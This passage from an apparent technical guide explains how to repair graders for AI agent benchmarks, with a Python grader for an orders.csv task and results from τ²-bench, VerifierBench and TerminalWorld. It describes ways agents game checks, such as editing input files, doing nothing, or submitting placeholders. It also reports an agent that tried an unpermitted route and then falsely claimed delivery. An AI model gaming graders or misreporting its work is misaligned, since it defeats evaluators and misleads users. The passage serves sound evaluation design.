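The same comparison can detect changes to `orders.csv`. The original instruction does not mention changing the file, so the author should first add a sentence telling the agent not to change it. In the repaired grader below, `before` is a folder with a saved copy of the starting files, and `after` is the folder the agent worked in.

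```python
import csv, json

def rows(path):
    return list(csv.DictReader(open(path)))

def expected(orders):
    revenue, spent = 0, {}
    for o in orders:
        if o["status"] != "refunded":
            amount = float(o["amount"])
            revenue += amount
            spent[o["customer"]] = spent.get(o["customer"], 0) + amount
    return revenue, max(spent, key=spent.get)

def repaired(before, after):
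    original = rows(before / "orders.csv")
    revenue, top = expected(original)
    try:
        s = json.load(open(after / "summary.json"))
        return (abs(s["total_revenue"] - revenue) < 0.005
                and s["top_customer"].strip() == top
                and rows(after / "orders.csv") == original)
    except (OSError, ValueError, KeyError, TypeError, AttributeError):
        return False
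```

The function calculates the expected answer from the saved copy so that an agent can't change it by editing `orders.csv`. It does this before the `try`, so a missing copy stops the grader with an error instead of failing every agent. Yin and colleagues similarly recommend separating failures to run from failed requirements.

With the extra row in the file, the grader accepts 270 and "Ben". It rejects a missing file, the placeholder, the right revenue with a blank customer, and the 320 and "Ana" that an agent would report if it forgot the refund. It also rejects a correct summary if the agent has deleted a row from `orders.csv`.

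### When the right action is no action

Comparing database states doesn't catch an agent that does nothing when the correct final state is the same as the starting one. Zhang, Bai and colleagues found 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench whose reference solution changes no data. An agent that does nothing passes the database check on all 24 and gets full marks on 23.

A better database check can't fix this, because the database ends up the same whether the agent politely refuses or says nothing. In practice, the grader also needs the agent's reply and the record of its actions.

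Evidence from the conversation is easier to fake than evidence from the state, so Veritas tells the model that writes a grader to use the conversation only for what the state can't show. In one τ²-bench task, a grader written without this rule accepted an agent because a date of birth appeared in the conversation, although the database contained no record of an identity check. The grader written with the rule rejected the agent.

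When the policy forbids a refund, the grader can require the agent to look up the booking, refuse, and give the right reason, such as that the ticket is non-refundable. The reason matters most, because an agent could look up a booking and refuse every request without reading the policy. The OSWorld patch failed because it required three actions before an agent could declare a task infeasible, but didn't require the right reason.

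An agent's replies can matter even when it also changes something. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two attempts at delivering audio clips. Both agents first tried a route they had no permission to use, and the system blocked them. One apologised, while the other falsely claimed to have delivered the clips. Both later got permission and delivered the clips, and a model-written grader gave both full reward because it never read their replies. The grader was right about the delivery, but the instruction also asked for an accurate report of the delivery's status, and the grader was vacuous on that requirement.

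An agent can still pass with a placeholder when the task requires a written report. If it must remove duplicate orders from a file that has none, the correct report is an empty list, which the agent could also submit without reading the file. The report should include something that depends on the data, such as the number of orders from each customer.

### What a stricter check can break

Every condition that rejects wrong work can also reject correct work. The repaired grader ignores the order of the fields, accepts 270.0 for 270 and allows a space after "Ben". It compares the rows of `orders.csv` rather than its bytes, so an agent that saved the file with different line endings would still pass. A grader that compared `summary.json` character by character with a stored copy would do equally well on the four wrong submissions, but it would reject correct work because of some of these differences.

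Each repaired check therefore needs to be tested again on several correct solutions that differ in ways the task allows. VerifierBench has about six such solutions per task besides the reference solution. Across all tasks, 840 of them differ only in presentation, and 504 use another method or route.

Test submissions have to vary in ways that challenge the grader's conditions. Yin and colleagues describe a grader for a bug in Django, a framework for building websites, that rejected changes to certain source files even though the task allowed them. The agent had tested the grader with a correct fix in a permitted file. More fixes in the same place would not have revealed the mistake. Wrong submissions wouldn't have either, since a wrong fix in a forbidden file should fail anyway. Yin and colleagues recommend tracing each condition back to the instruction, the tools or the rules of the environment,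 and then testing the grader with a correct solution that would violate the condition if the condition were unjustified.

Adding more checks can make a grader worse overall. Veritas gives its model nine principles for writing graders, such as judging outcomes instead of methods and using the loosest comparison that still separates right from wrong. Without these principles, the model wrote more assertions and rejected more correct work on τ²-bench. Its agreement with the official verdicts fell from 0.79 to 0.25, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The same coding agent without any of Veritas's additions scored 0.56. Even with the principles, Veritas's graders accepted only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench.

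Some requirements leave no evidence that the grader can see. Veritas tells the model to declare such a requirement unchecked rather than invent a substitute. That leaves a known gap, which is better than a condition that looks like a check and rejects honest work. TerminalWorld addresses the reverse problem, in which the tests examine something that the instruction never mentioned. The agent can then add it to the instruction.

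A low pass rate does not prove that a repair worked, because broken tasks are also hard to pass. In one set of AutoGym tasks, 57% of the 350 candidates were hard for Claude Opus 4.6. After three rounds of repair and the removal of tasks that were still faulty, 39% of the remaining 280 were hard. Noronha and colleagues attribute the difference to faults in environments, answers and graders.

### What passing every trial leaves open

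The trials test whether the grader matches its author's understanding of the task. If a model wrongly counts refunds as revenue, its reference solution can produce 250 and its grader can accept that answer. The model might even offer the correct answer, 200, as a near miss. Every trial would succeed, but the grader would fail every agent that does the task properly.

TerminalWorld measures a similar problem. Three of its researchers examined 150 of the 1,530 finished tasks, all of which had passed the three trials. Each researcher read the original recording, wrote down what the person had wanted to do, and compared that with the instruction, solution and tests. By majority vote, they judged that 136 tasks (90.7%) were faithful to the person's intent and 14 had drifted from it. In some of those 14, a side effect of the person's work had become the goal, and in others an imitation had replaced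 the real workflow. The tests could be correct for the task as written and still not measure the work in the recording.

The trials also cover only the mistakes that someone thought of. VerifierBench averages about 15 wrong submissions per task, and a real agent may make a mistake that none of them contain. Zhang, Bai and colleagues caution that real attempts may also be harder to judge than the submissions they constructed. This matters more during training, because the model produces thousands of attempts and learns from whichever ones pass. Developers can read a sample of the passing attempts and add any wrong ones to the trials. They can then repair the grader and run all the correct solutions through it again.
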